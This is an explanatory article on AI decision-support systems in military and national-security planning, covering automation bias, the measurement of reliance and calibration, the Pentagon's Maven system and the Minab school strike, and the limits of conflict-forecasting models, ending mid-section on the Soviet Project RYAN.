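# AI decision support in national security and economic planning, and over-reliance on it by senior decision-makers

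## What AI decision support is and what counts as relying on it too much

AI decision support is the use of software to analyse data and offer assessments, forecasts or options to a person, who accepts or rejects them. Governments use such systems to forecast crises, assemble intelligence and draft options for commanders and ministers. Early systems, which predate modern AI, applied rules that programmers had written by hand, while current ones mostly learn patterns from data. Many now include a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write documents.

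An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person's intervention, so a false identification can lead directly to a death. With decision support, the danger is indirect. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a false output causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Changing a setting can move a system from one category to the other. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. When a person does decide, much depends on how that person treats the advice.

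### From data to decision

Advice usually passes through several steps before it reaches a senior decision-maker (a head of government, minister, top commander or central banker). Satellites, intercepts, statistical offices and news reports supply data. A model turns the data into an output, and an analyst weighs that output against other evidence and writes an assessment. Staff then shorten the assessment to a page or a briefing of a few minutes, which the leader uses to decide.

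*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a military example from the middle of this range. Analysts ask a system to find and rank targets. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian damage for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already nearby. The revised plan needs a munition with a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer weigh the target's escape against more civilian harm, and a human formally authorises the strike. But the software has already determined which targets rank highest and which plans are available, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this shapes the decision before it reaches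 the commander. The US military's Maven Smart System is the best-known system of this type.

The meaning of a model's estimate can also change as staff pass it up to a senior decision-maker. Suppose a model puts the chance of an invasion by a neighbouring state at 30%. The analyst, who remembers two false alarms, writes that an invasion is "possible". The briefer, short of time, lists it among the week's main threats, and the minister leaves believing that an attack is coming. Even if the model was sound, the minister's belief no longer matches its estimate.

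How an error shows itself depends on what the system returns. Blanchard and Bruun sort the functions of decision support into indicating, predicting and recommending, and one product may do all of them. In practice the outputs take three forms:

- **A detection or classification**, such as "these shapes are armoured vehicles". It is right or wrong, and someone can often check it by taking another look. The errors are false alarms and misses.
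- **A probability**, such as a 30% chance of invasion. No single outcome can show it to be right or wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%.
- **Written analysis and options**, for instance an assessment with three courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for a leader. Facts, guesses and judgements of value stand side by side in the same prose, and the worst fault may be a fourth plan that never appears.

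For all these forms, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between predictions that follow from physical laws and predictions about people, for whom there are no accurate models and few direct observations. Data on war are also scarce, and the answer to a question like "What will the enemy do?" remains somewhat uncertain however good the software is. CSET also warns that language models can present false information confidently and make up justifications for it, which is a problem for a reader who treats fluent reasons as a sign of careful work.

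### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. The term comes largely from research on cockpits. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes two kinds of mistake it may produce. A commission error happens when a person acts on a machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite information that contradicts it, as when a minister orders mobilisation on a false warning. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, as when a minister does not prepare for an attack that the warning system failed to detect.

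The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". By this definition, the fault is that people stop looking for evidence, even if their decision turns out to be right. Alberdi et al. (2009) are wary of the word "over-reliance" because it suggests one cause, a person who trusts too much, when several different mechanisms can produce the same mistake. An agency that assumes this single cause will turn to training or new procedures, which do not address all of the causes.

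People can also rely too little on a machine's advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject that advice even when it is the better guide. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had 361 people play admissions officers who forecast how well business students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results, some made the forecasts themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their pay on ten more students. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, including people who had just watched it beat their own. This was because they had seen the model make mistakes, which they tolerated less from a machine than from a person.

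People are not always averse to AI, though. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports a meta-analysis of 163 studies, with over 82,000 reactions in 93 decision contexts. People preferred AI only when they thought both that it was more capable than humans and that the task did not require attention to an individual's circumstances. It is unclear whether a prime minister would see a crisis as that sort of task, and one who regards it as a contest of personalities may well not.

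### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

Researchers usually classify reliance by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives figures for the four possible cases from an experiment in which an AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials.

| | Person followed the advice | Person rejected the advice |
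|---|---|---|
| **Advice was right** | Appropriate reliance: 54.2% of trials | Under-reliance: 20.8% |
| **Advice was wrong** | Over-reliance: 15.3% | Appropriate reliance: 9.7% |

A commission error, which is following a machine's wrong advice, counts as over-reliance. An omission error, which is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, also counts if we treat the lack of an alert as advice that nothing is wrong.

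The same participants rejected about 28% of the good advice and followed about 61% of the bad, so they relied on the AI too little in some cases and too much in others. They behaved appropriately in 63.9% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have reached by following every recommendation. The AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they overruled it.

Richer displays made participants more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. When participants got separate advice for each type of input, together with explanations, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. They accepted correct advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Appropriate reliance still rose because most of the advice was correct.

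Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, regard this kind of result as a sign that the usual definition is faulty. If a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person would seem to be using it too little; yet the table often puts most of the loss under over-reliance. Their remedy is to define reliance as a probability:

reliance = P(person follows the AI, given that the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own)

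Guo and colleagues measure reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgment, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. A person over-relies if this probability is higher than it would be for an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower. Guo and colleagues distinguish the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss. The distinction matters in practice because telling people how accurate the system is may correct the overall rate without helping them spot a particular bad recommendation.

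Their definition also avoids judging decision-makers by hindsight. Suppose a leader accepts a well-founded 90% forecast and the less likely outcome occurs. This counts as over-reliance in the table because the advice turned out to be wrong, but accepting it was reasonable given the odds known at the time.

Identifying over-reliance requires knowing what the person thought before seeing the advice. Otherwise, a minister who already expected an invasion and then read a mistaken forecast of one would be counted as over-relying on the forecast, even though it changed nothing. Experimenters therefore ask participants for an answer, show them the advice and let them revise. This separates people who abandoned a correct answer for the machine's wrong one from people who were wrong from the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this sequence in 20 of the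 22 studies they reviewed.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of how people revise their answers after seeing an AI's. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move toward the AI's answer, as a fraction of the initial gap. Someone who starts at 40%, sees a forecast of 80% and ends at 60% has moved half the distance, which is a weight of 0.5. Neither measure shows whether the person was right to change their answer.

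### Scoring probabilities

Forecasts need a finer measure than "right" or "wrong". Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims a 70% chance of being true, about 70% of them turn out to be true.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a probability forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. If nine out of ten events forecast at 90% happen, the average score is 0.09. If only six happen, the average is 0.33, so the overconfident forecaster does worse than someone who answers 50% to every question, which always scores 0.25.

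The score comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. The algebra shows why it works. Someone who believes that an event has probability p, and announces q, can expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

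The first term on the right is zero only when q equals p, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. If p is the true chance, the second term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can remove.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In Brier's worked example it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who had announced 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and could not have told anyone which days needed an umbrella. This constant forecast merely repeats the base rate, which is how often an event occurs before one considers any specific evidence. It scores 0.21, against about 0.10 for the real forecasts, which did distinguish wet periods from dry ones. (Brier's own figures, 0.42 and 0.19, are twice as large because he added up the errors for rain and for no rain.)

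### Operators and leaders

Much of the research on automation bias concerns people at a screen. In Skitka's flight simulator, participants dealt with a hundred events in just over an hour. An automated aid prompted them, and they could check every prompt against gauges beside it that they knew were always accurate. The experimenter knew the correct response to each prompt.

A head of government has no such gauge. The advice arrives through staff, and the leader may not know that a sentence in the briefing began as a model's output. If an analyst accepts a false detection and the leader reasonably trusts the analyst, the reliance on the machine happened several levels below the leader. Requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect, known as having a human in the loop, does not by itself solve this, because that person approves what the staff has passed on. A leader who asks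 a chatbot directly gets the output first-hand but loses the analyst's check.

Leaders' decisions are also few and unlike one another. A person may decide on war once in a career, and handling a banking crisis is little preparation for it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials from NATO allies and partner states, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and loses. The loss alone can't show whether the general's judgement was bad or the general was unlucky. The usual way to find out is to collect many 70% judgements and count the victories, but important events in this field are rare, officials seldom state explicit probabilities, and the most important judgements are often secret.

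Feedback on a decision comes late, if at all, and the decision itself may make it hard to interpret. Suppose a government mobilises after a warning that a neighbour will invade, and no invasion follows. Either the warning was false or the mobilisation deterred the attack. Someone filling in the table could defend classifying the case as either over-reliance or appropriate reliance, and even the neighbour's archives, opened thirty years later, might not settle it. The same problem arises when a central bank raises interest rates because of an inflation forecast and the inflation does not arrive.

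Often there is no agreed right answer, even after the decision has been made. Whether to risk a war to protect an ally, or to accept more unemployment for lower inflation, depends partly on what one values. Experiments on personal and moral advice have the same problem. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which studies how people choose among AI advisers in such cases, cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. If that carries over to politics, a leader who already favours a strike is less likely to notice a bad argument for one. Counting how often leaders change their minds after AI advice would miss this problem, because this leader already agreed with the advice.

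To measure over-reliance among senior decision-makers, researchers would need to know what the AI system produced, what the leader believed beforehand, what the leader then did, and whether the advice was sound. Governments rarely have all of this information for a single decision, let alone for enough decisions to calculate a rate, so researchers use indirect evidence. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, often working on tasks outside their expertise. Scholars disagree about how far such findings apply to officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* describes some studies that find much the same psychological tendencies in officials and the public, and others that find biases in officials that are not prominent in the public. Testing officials directly helps, but they put less effort into a survey question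 than a real decision, so their answers are evidence of their first intuitions, before any staff work or debate with colleagues.

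## How military command systems turn data into advice

The US military's Maven Smart System grew out of a problem in Iraq and Afghanistan, where American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, wanted software to review the footage first. According to the website Lawfare, one of his colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos, and the model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The Pentagon approved Project Maven in April 2017. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over, and its software now underlies the system.

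Much of what the public knows about how Maven works comes from video demonstrations, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and Palantir's own documents. A Washington think tank has drawn these together in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

### From sensor to commander's screen

Maven draws on sensor feeds and databases. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected 179 of them, and the number has grown since. They include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. The system also holds the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. Nobody can recheck all these sources for every target, so analysts rely on whoever maintains each database to update an entry when the place it describes changes.

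Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from example images, then search the satellite and drone pictures. When a model detects a possible target, a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen. The analyst compares the model's label with the picture and accepts or rejects it. This is probably the easiest check in the process, because the claim and the evidence are side by side. But if the model misses a missile launcher, nobody reviews it unless they go looking for it, which is how an omission error starts. The models' accuracy also varies with conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

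Data fusion puts these detections on one map with all the other data. The analyst then checks whether the sources agree, for example by comparing a photograph of a suspected radar site with signals intercepted from the same spot. Before Maven, this could mean collecting printouts from terminals in different places, and Cukor has said that people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024) that a single sensor can flood the data stream from one area, so that both people and computers give it too much weight.

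A language model works on top of the fused data. Palantir provides it through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, where users can ask questions in ordinary English, upload documents for analysis and set up assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. He said they also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

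These answers are harder to check than a yellow box. If the model answers that an enemy brigade is preparing to withdraw, that conclusion rests on many detections and a guess about what people intend. To check it, the analyst has to go back through the detections and ask what else could explain them.

After a user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The Pentagon's public demonstrations show users comparing the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer can confirm those figures with arithmetic, but not the staff's judgments about which possible targets are lawful and which of those matter most.

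The request then goes up the chain of command for approval. The software adapts what each person sees to their role and security clearance. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) outlines what different users might get from such a system. An air defender would see possible airborne threats and the units able to intercept them. A regional commander would see unusual patterns in an adversary's behaviour, an assessment of the risks and suggestions for deterring the adversary.

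The most senior user therefore receives the output furthest from the raw data. A commander can judge whether a strike fits the campaign and whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable, but has to trust the analyst's labels. Once a strike is approved, a user can order it from the same interface and watch its effects through the sensors. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover this kind of software.

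### What the speed figures measure

The best-known figure for Maven's benefits comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 people, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. Her team interviewed corps members, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise.

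This compares an exercise with a war. Scarlet Dragon begins with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets, where misidentifying a building kills nobody. The comparison is also about efficiency, and General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, assessed its progress in those terms. Army leaders then hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, each a choice to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

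Language models may have made targeting even faster. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that they make it five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. But staffs can prepare an opening day's targets long beforehand, so we can't infer from the strike rate how long anyone spent checking each one.

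CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour or quality of judgement. It gives figures for staff, time and targets struck, but not for how many targets the analysts had identified correctly.

### When such advice is reliable

CSET proposes that commanders judge a system by its scope, its data and the way people interact with it.

A system with a narrow scope is easier to trust because its developers can test it on the job it will do. One example is a tool that works out what ground a sniper could see from a given point. Even a narrow system becomes less reliable when the setting differs from its training data. Probasco and colleagues note that models for predicting shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Similarly, a model that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston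 might do badly in Germany or Russia. Probasco and colleagues are more worried about products that companies advertise as an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, write plans and send commands to a drone. Nobody has clearly marked which of these tasks the developers have tested, so operators are likely to use the system for untested ones.

Maven ranks aircraft by fuel and distance, a narrow task that follows physical laws. It also generates explanations of what an adversary intends, which is a broader task that physical laws don't govern.

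The second condition is that the training data support the system's conclusions. Weather forecasters have a vast number of measurements of what they predict. Someone who wants to predict uprisings has a few hundred past cases at most, and data on an enemy army are incomplete because it hides its most valuable equipment. Developers sometimes fill such gaps with simulated data. This works for missiles and aircraft, whose behaviour engineers understand and can test, but for political questions nobody knows whether the simulation is right. Probasco and colleagues also cite research which found that few tactical or operational models had been adequately validated, except those based on physics. Commanders still receive models that have not been adequately validated, as an aid to thinking.

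The third condition concerns the people using the system. The justifications that language models make up tend to match what the user expects, and experiments have found that these justifications make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Wording also matters. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of the cases where three particular indicators had appeared. Given the second version, a commander can ask, for example, how many cases there were and whether they resembled the current one.

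Organisations can also undermine a good system. If headquarters expects a smaller staff to make decisions faster, each decision gets less attention, however well the analysts were trained.

### Growth since 2025

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. The number rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Much of the growth followed the start of the Iran war, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

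In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now also supports logistics, military readiness and budgeting. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This saves analysts from copying data between systems by hand, but it also leaves fewer separate systems whose records might contradict a mistaken entry.

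The Pentagon is expanding its use of AI as a matter of policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 set out its AI Acceleration Strategy, which includes a project to build AI agents for battle management and decision support, and GenAI.mil, a service that gives staff general-purpose commercial chatbots. In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a permanent line in the budget.

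Hegseth's memorandum also gave the Pentagon's digital and AI office authority to remove barriers to sharing data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think removing those barriers matters more than new software. They studied how AI might help supply ammunition to artillery units and plan air sorties, which now takes 72 hours. In both cases, much of the necessary information was in slides and spreadsheets that individual units kept for themselves.

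Other parts of the Pentagon have changed little, according to Canter's *Automating the Action Officer* (2026), which draws on his service as a staff officer in the Pentagon, the White House and the intelligence agencies. He writes that typical Pentagon staff officers still make charts, write papers, deliver briefings and coordinate between offices, essentially as their predecessors did in 1956. If he is right, a general may have AI-ranked options on a screen while the defence secretary reads a paper that someone wrote in the usual way.

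Outsiders may find it harder to follow these changes. President Trump ordered a rebranding of the Pentagon's AI office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have urged the office to give the public the kind of information it used to supply.

### The Minab school strike

During the Iran war, an AI-assisted report made a false claim about a Chinese ship's cargo. The consequences were far worse when a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) says the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted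 Minab Strike* (2026). The US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World published *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the system. If so, every later step may have worked as intended. The software could have located the building exactly and matched it with a suitable weapon, and an officer who checked the recommendation against the database would have found no discrepancy.

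Maven enabled the coordinated attack on 1,000 targets that day, one of which was the school. Bloomberg has reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. It is unclear whether people put the site on a list before the war and Maven only ranked it and paired it with a weapon, or whether a model picked it out of the data. It is also not publicly known whether an analyst looked at recent images of the building, or what the person who approved the strike saw. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which could be true in any of these cases.

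An investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike. The results remain unpublished. The military also delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

Until those results appear, it is premature to call Minab a case of automation bias. Officers working from the same outdated list on paper might have bombed the same school. The argument for blaming the system is that it let officers strike so many targets at once that nobody had time to recheck each entry. Testing this argument requires knowing how much checking took place before the war.

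The Pentagon had also closed a programme meant to prevent such deaths. Its 2022 civilian-harm strategy called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told her that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. Their view covers that whole period and is not a finding about Minab.

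After the strike, Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These checks could catch an old entry that conflicts with a newer picture, but they can't supply a fact missing from all the databases. They may also give the officer who approves a strike another reason to assume the checking is already done.

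### Israel, Ukraine and China

Israel's use of two targeting systems in Gaza also raises the question of how well human approval catches errors. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender identifies people as suspected militants. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that early in the war officers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's output, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If the error rate was 10%, an officer who approved every name on a list of 1,000 would approve about 100 people identified by mistake.

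The Israeli military rejects this account. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. The magazine relied on anonymous intelligence officers, while the military described what its procedures require. Both accounts could be accurate if officers skipped the procedure under pressure. Probasco and colleagues cite the reporting as an example of how an organisation can change a system's effect without changing the software. According to the reporting, officers used the tools under extensive oversight before October 2023, but policy then shifted and they stopped reviewing targets individually.

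Ukraine's Delta resembles Maven's shared map. It combines reports from drones, satellites and troops so that different units see the same battlefield picture. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group it with Gospel and Lavender as software that gathers intelligence from many sources, usually to support targeting, though they note substantial differences among the three.

The evidence on China is thinner. The People's Liberation Army has asked developers for software to model the decisions of battalion and company commanders, and a Chinese company, StarSee, offers what it calls a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System". The request and the company's sales description are not enough to establish how often Chinese commanders use such tools or how well they work.

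### Who can alter the adviser

Maven's language functions have depended on a commercial model, which was Anthropic's Claude when the Iran war began. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks.

By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over their contract. The Pentagon wanted it to allow "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in their Pentagon work. President Trump told all federal agencies to phase out Claude within six months.

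Courts have disagreed about the label. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

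The majority's reasoning would apply to other suppliers too. A developer can change a model's answers by retraining it or altering its standing instructions, and an officer reading those answers might not notice. The government can also change the advice by insisting on different terms or choosing another company's model.

SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that the department was "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch, because fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. He wants several suppliers, which would make the military less dependent on any one company, but a different model may make different mistakes. An analyst who has learned when to doubt one model would have to learn this again for the next, and CSET's conditions would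 require new testing of each replacement on the tasks it takes over.

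## Forecasting wars and crises with statistical models and language models

Military software like Maven mostly describes what is on the ground now, while conflict-warning models estimate where violence will occur over the coming months or years. Governments and aid agencies use these forecasts to plan. By 2026, the best forecasting systems built on language models had roughly caught up with top human forecasters on short, well-defined questions. Neither kind of system has a comparable record of forecasting wars that break out where there was peace.

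### How a conflict-warning model works

Developers of conflict forecasting models start with event data, which are records of past violence with a date, a place and a number of deaths. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University, uses records from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. Its team divides the data by country and month, and for some regions by squares about 55 kilometres wide. The team then adds indicators for each unit, such as recent deaths, economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions.

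The team then pairs each set of indicators with what happened there some months later, and fits a model to these past cases. Machine-learning methods can find patterns that nobody specified, such as that fighting across a border matters more in some kinds of state than in others. Given the latest indicators, the model returns a probability of violence, or an expected number of deaths, for each place in each coming month. To test the model, the team fits it to data up to a certain date and compares its forecasts with what happened next.

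VIEWS has published monthly forecasts since July 2018, at first only for Africa, according to ViEWS's *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022). The forecasts now extend three years ahead. The British, German and Canadian governments use them, but PRIO (2026) reports that the VIEWS team rarely learns how.

PRIO (2025) forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026, more than in any other country but less than half of the 59,600 already recorded there in 2025. The estimate is an average that allows for the war ending, so it could be far too low if the war continues and far too high if it stops. VIEWS also tends to underestimate deaths. The projection for Sudan more than doubled in a month, so a minister reading a briefing paper a few weeks old could have seen less than half the current figure.

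### How much better than a simple guess?

VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. But wars often continue from one year to the next, so repeating the previous year's list would probably have identified many of them too.

A harder test compares a model with a "no-change" forecast, which repeats the latest observation. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) does this for the 2020 version of VIEWS over 36 months. Violence involving a government occurred in about 0.5% of the squares in a given month. Average precision measures how well a model ranks those squares above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.005, the no-change forecast scored 0.13 and VIEWS scored 0.272.

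On the Brier score, where lower is better, VIEWS got 0.005 and the no-change forecast got 0.007. This is weak evidence that VIEWS can give useful warnings, because the events are so rare that a forecast of 0% for every square in every month would also score about 0.005.

The social and economic indicators seem to add little. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* introduces HydraNet, a model that uses only past violence. It reached an average precision of 0.304, although its Brier score of 0.009 was worse. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes another such model, which nearly matched the best version of VIEWS. Much of the skill in this field comes from violence recurring where it has recently occurred. Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they are made. HydraNet's average precision fell from about 0.6 at the start of the three years to below 0.25 at the end.

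Forecasts built this way can predict violence over too wide an area around a known conflict. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares along the Kenya–Somalia border, but only seven squares had that many. This example may not be typical, because it comes from *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents a rival model that predicted eight such squares.

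New wars are harder to forecast than ongoing ones. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, report that most models in an earlier competition did worse than a no-change forecast on common measures. Even sophisticated models missed outbreaks in previously peaceful places. Since 87% of country-months have no conflict deaths, the safest single-number forecast for a quiet country is close to zero, even when tensions are building there.

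Hegre and colleagues asked 13 teams to forecast deaths in future months as a range of outcomes with probabilities, because an average can hide the risk of a massacre. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2, but only the first calls for a plan to deal with a massacre. In February 2025, PRIO reported that a benchmark called Conflictology was leading for both countries and grid squares. For a country, it simply uses the death counts from the previous 12 months as the range of possible outcomes.

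### Raven Sentry in Afghanistan

The US military built a model to warn of insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, where such attacks were common. Thomas Spahr, an Army intelligence officer, describes it in *Raven Sentry* (2024). American troops were leaving the country in 2019, and the intelligence staff expected to have fewer people and sensors to spot attacks in preparation. They worked with outside engineers to train the model on records of past attacks and fed it unclassified data, including weather, news, social media and commercial satellite images. The model warned which district and provincial centres were at risk.

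By October 2020 the system was about 70% accurate, roughly the same as human analysts, and it worked much faster. The project ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021, too soon to tell how well the system would have adapted as the Taliban changed tactics.

An accuracy of 70% could mean that an attack followed 70% of the warnings, or that the model predicted 70% of the attacks. A commander needs to know which, because the two rates can differ widely.

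### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose attacks occur in 1% of weeks. A model raises an alarm before 90% of them, and also raises one in 5% of the weeks without an attack. Over 10,000 weeks, this gives:

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| **No alarm** | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, which is about 15%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

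P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

An alarm from the model raises the estimated chance of an attack from 1% to 15%, but a leader who hears that "a system that catches 90% of attacks has raised an alarm" may well conclude that an attack is 90% likely. The increase is large enough to justify a second look or minor precautions, such as recalling officers from leave, but not a mobilisation that the other side might take for the start of a war.

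The leader will also see about three alarms a year and a real attack only about once in two years. After several false alarms, many people would start to ignore the system, and the next alarm could be real. In a week without an alarm, the chance of attack drops to about 0.1%, but nobody will be ready for the ten attacks in that row.

Catching more attacks would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, which would be only 17% even if the model caught every attack. Cutting false alarms from 5% of quiet weeks to 1% would raise that share to 48%. The frequency of attacks matters just as much. On a front where attacks come in 20% of weeks, 82% of the original model's alarms would be real. A good record in a place like Afghanistan is therefore weak evidence of how often the same software's alarms would be right on a quiet border.

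An alarm from a second system with the same error rates would bring the chance to about 77%, if the two systems' errors were independent. A leader can't tell from a one-line warning whether the errors are independent, so the briefing has to include the base rate, the record of false alarms and the sources behind each system.

### RYAN and the signs of a nuclear attack

Some events have no past cases from which to calculate these rates. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried to build a warning system for one such event, a surprise nuclear attack by NATO. Soviet commanders had lived through the German invasion of 1941 and did not want to be caught unprepared again. Project RYAN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", collected signs that the West was preparing a first strike. The KGB told its agents to make this their "main objective", according to the National Security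 Archive (2018), a research group in Washington.

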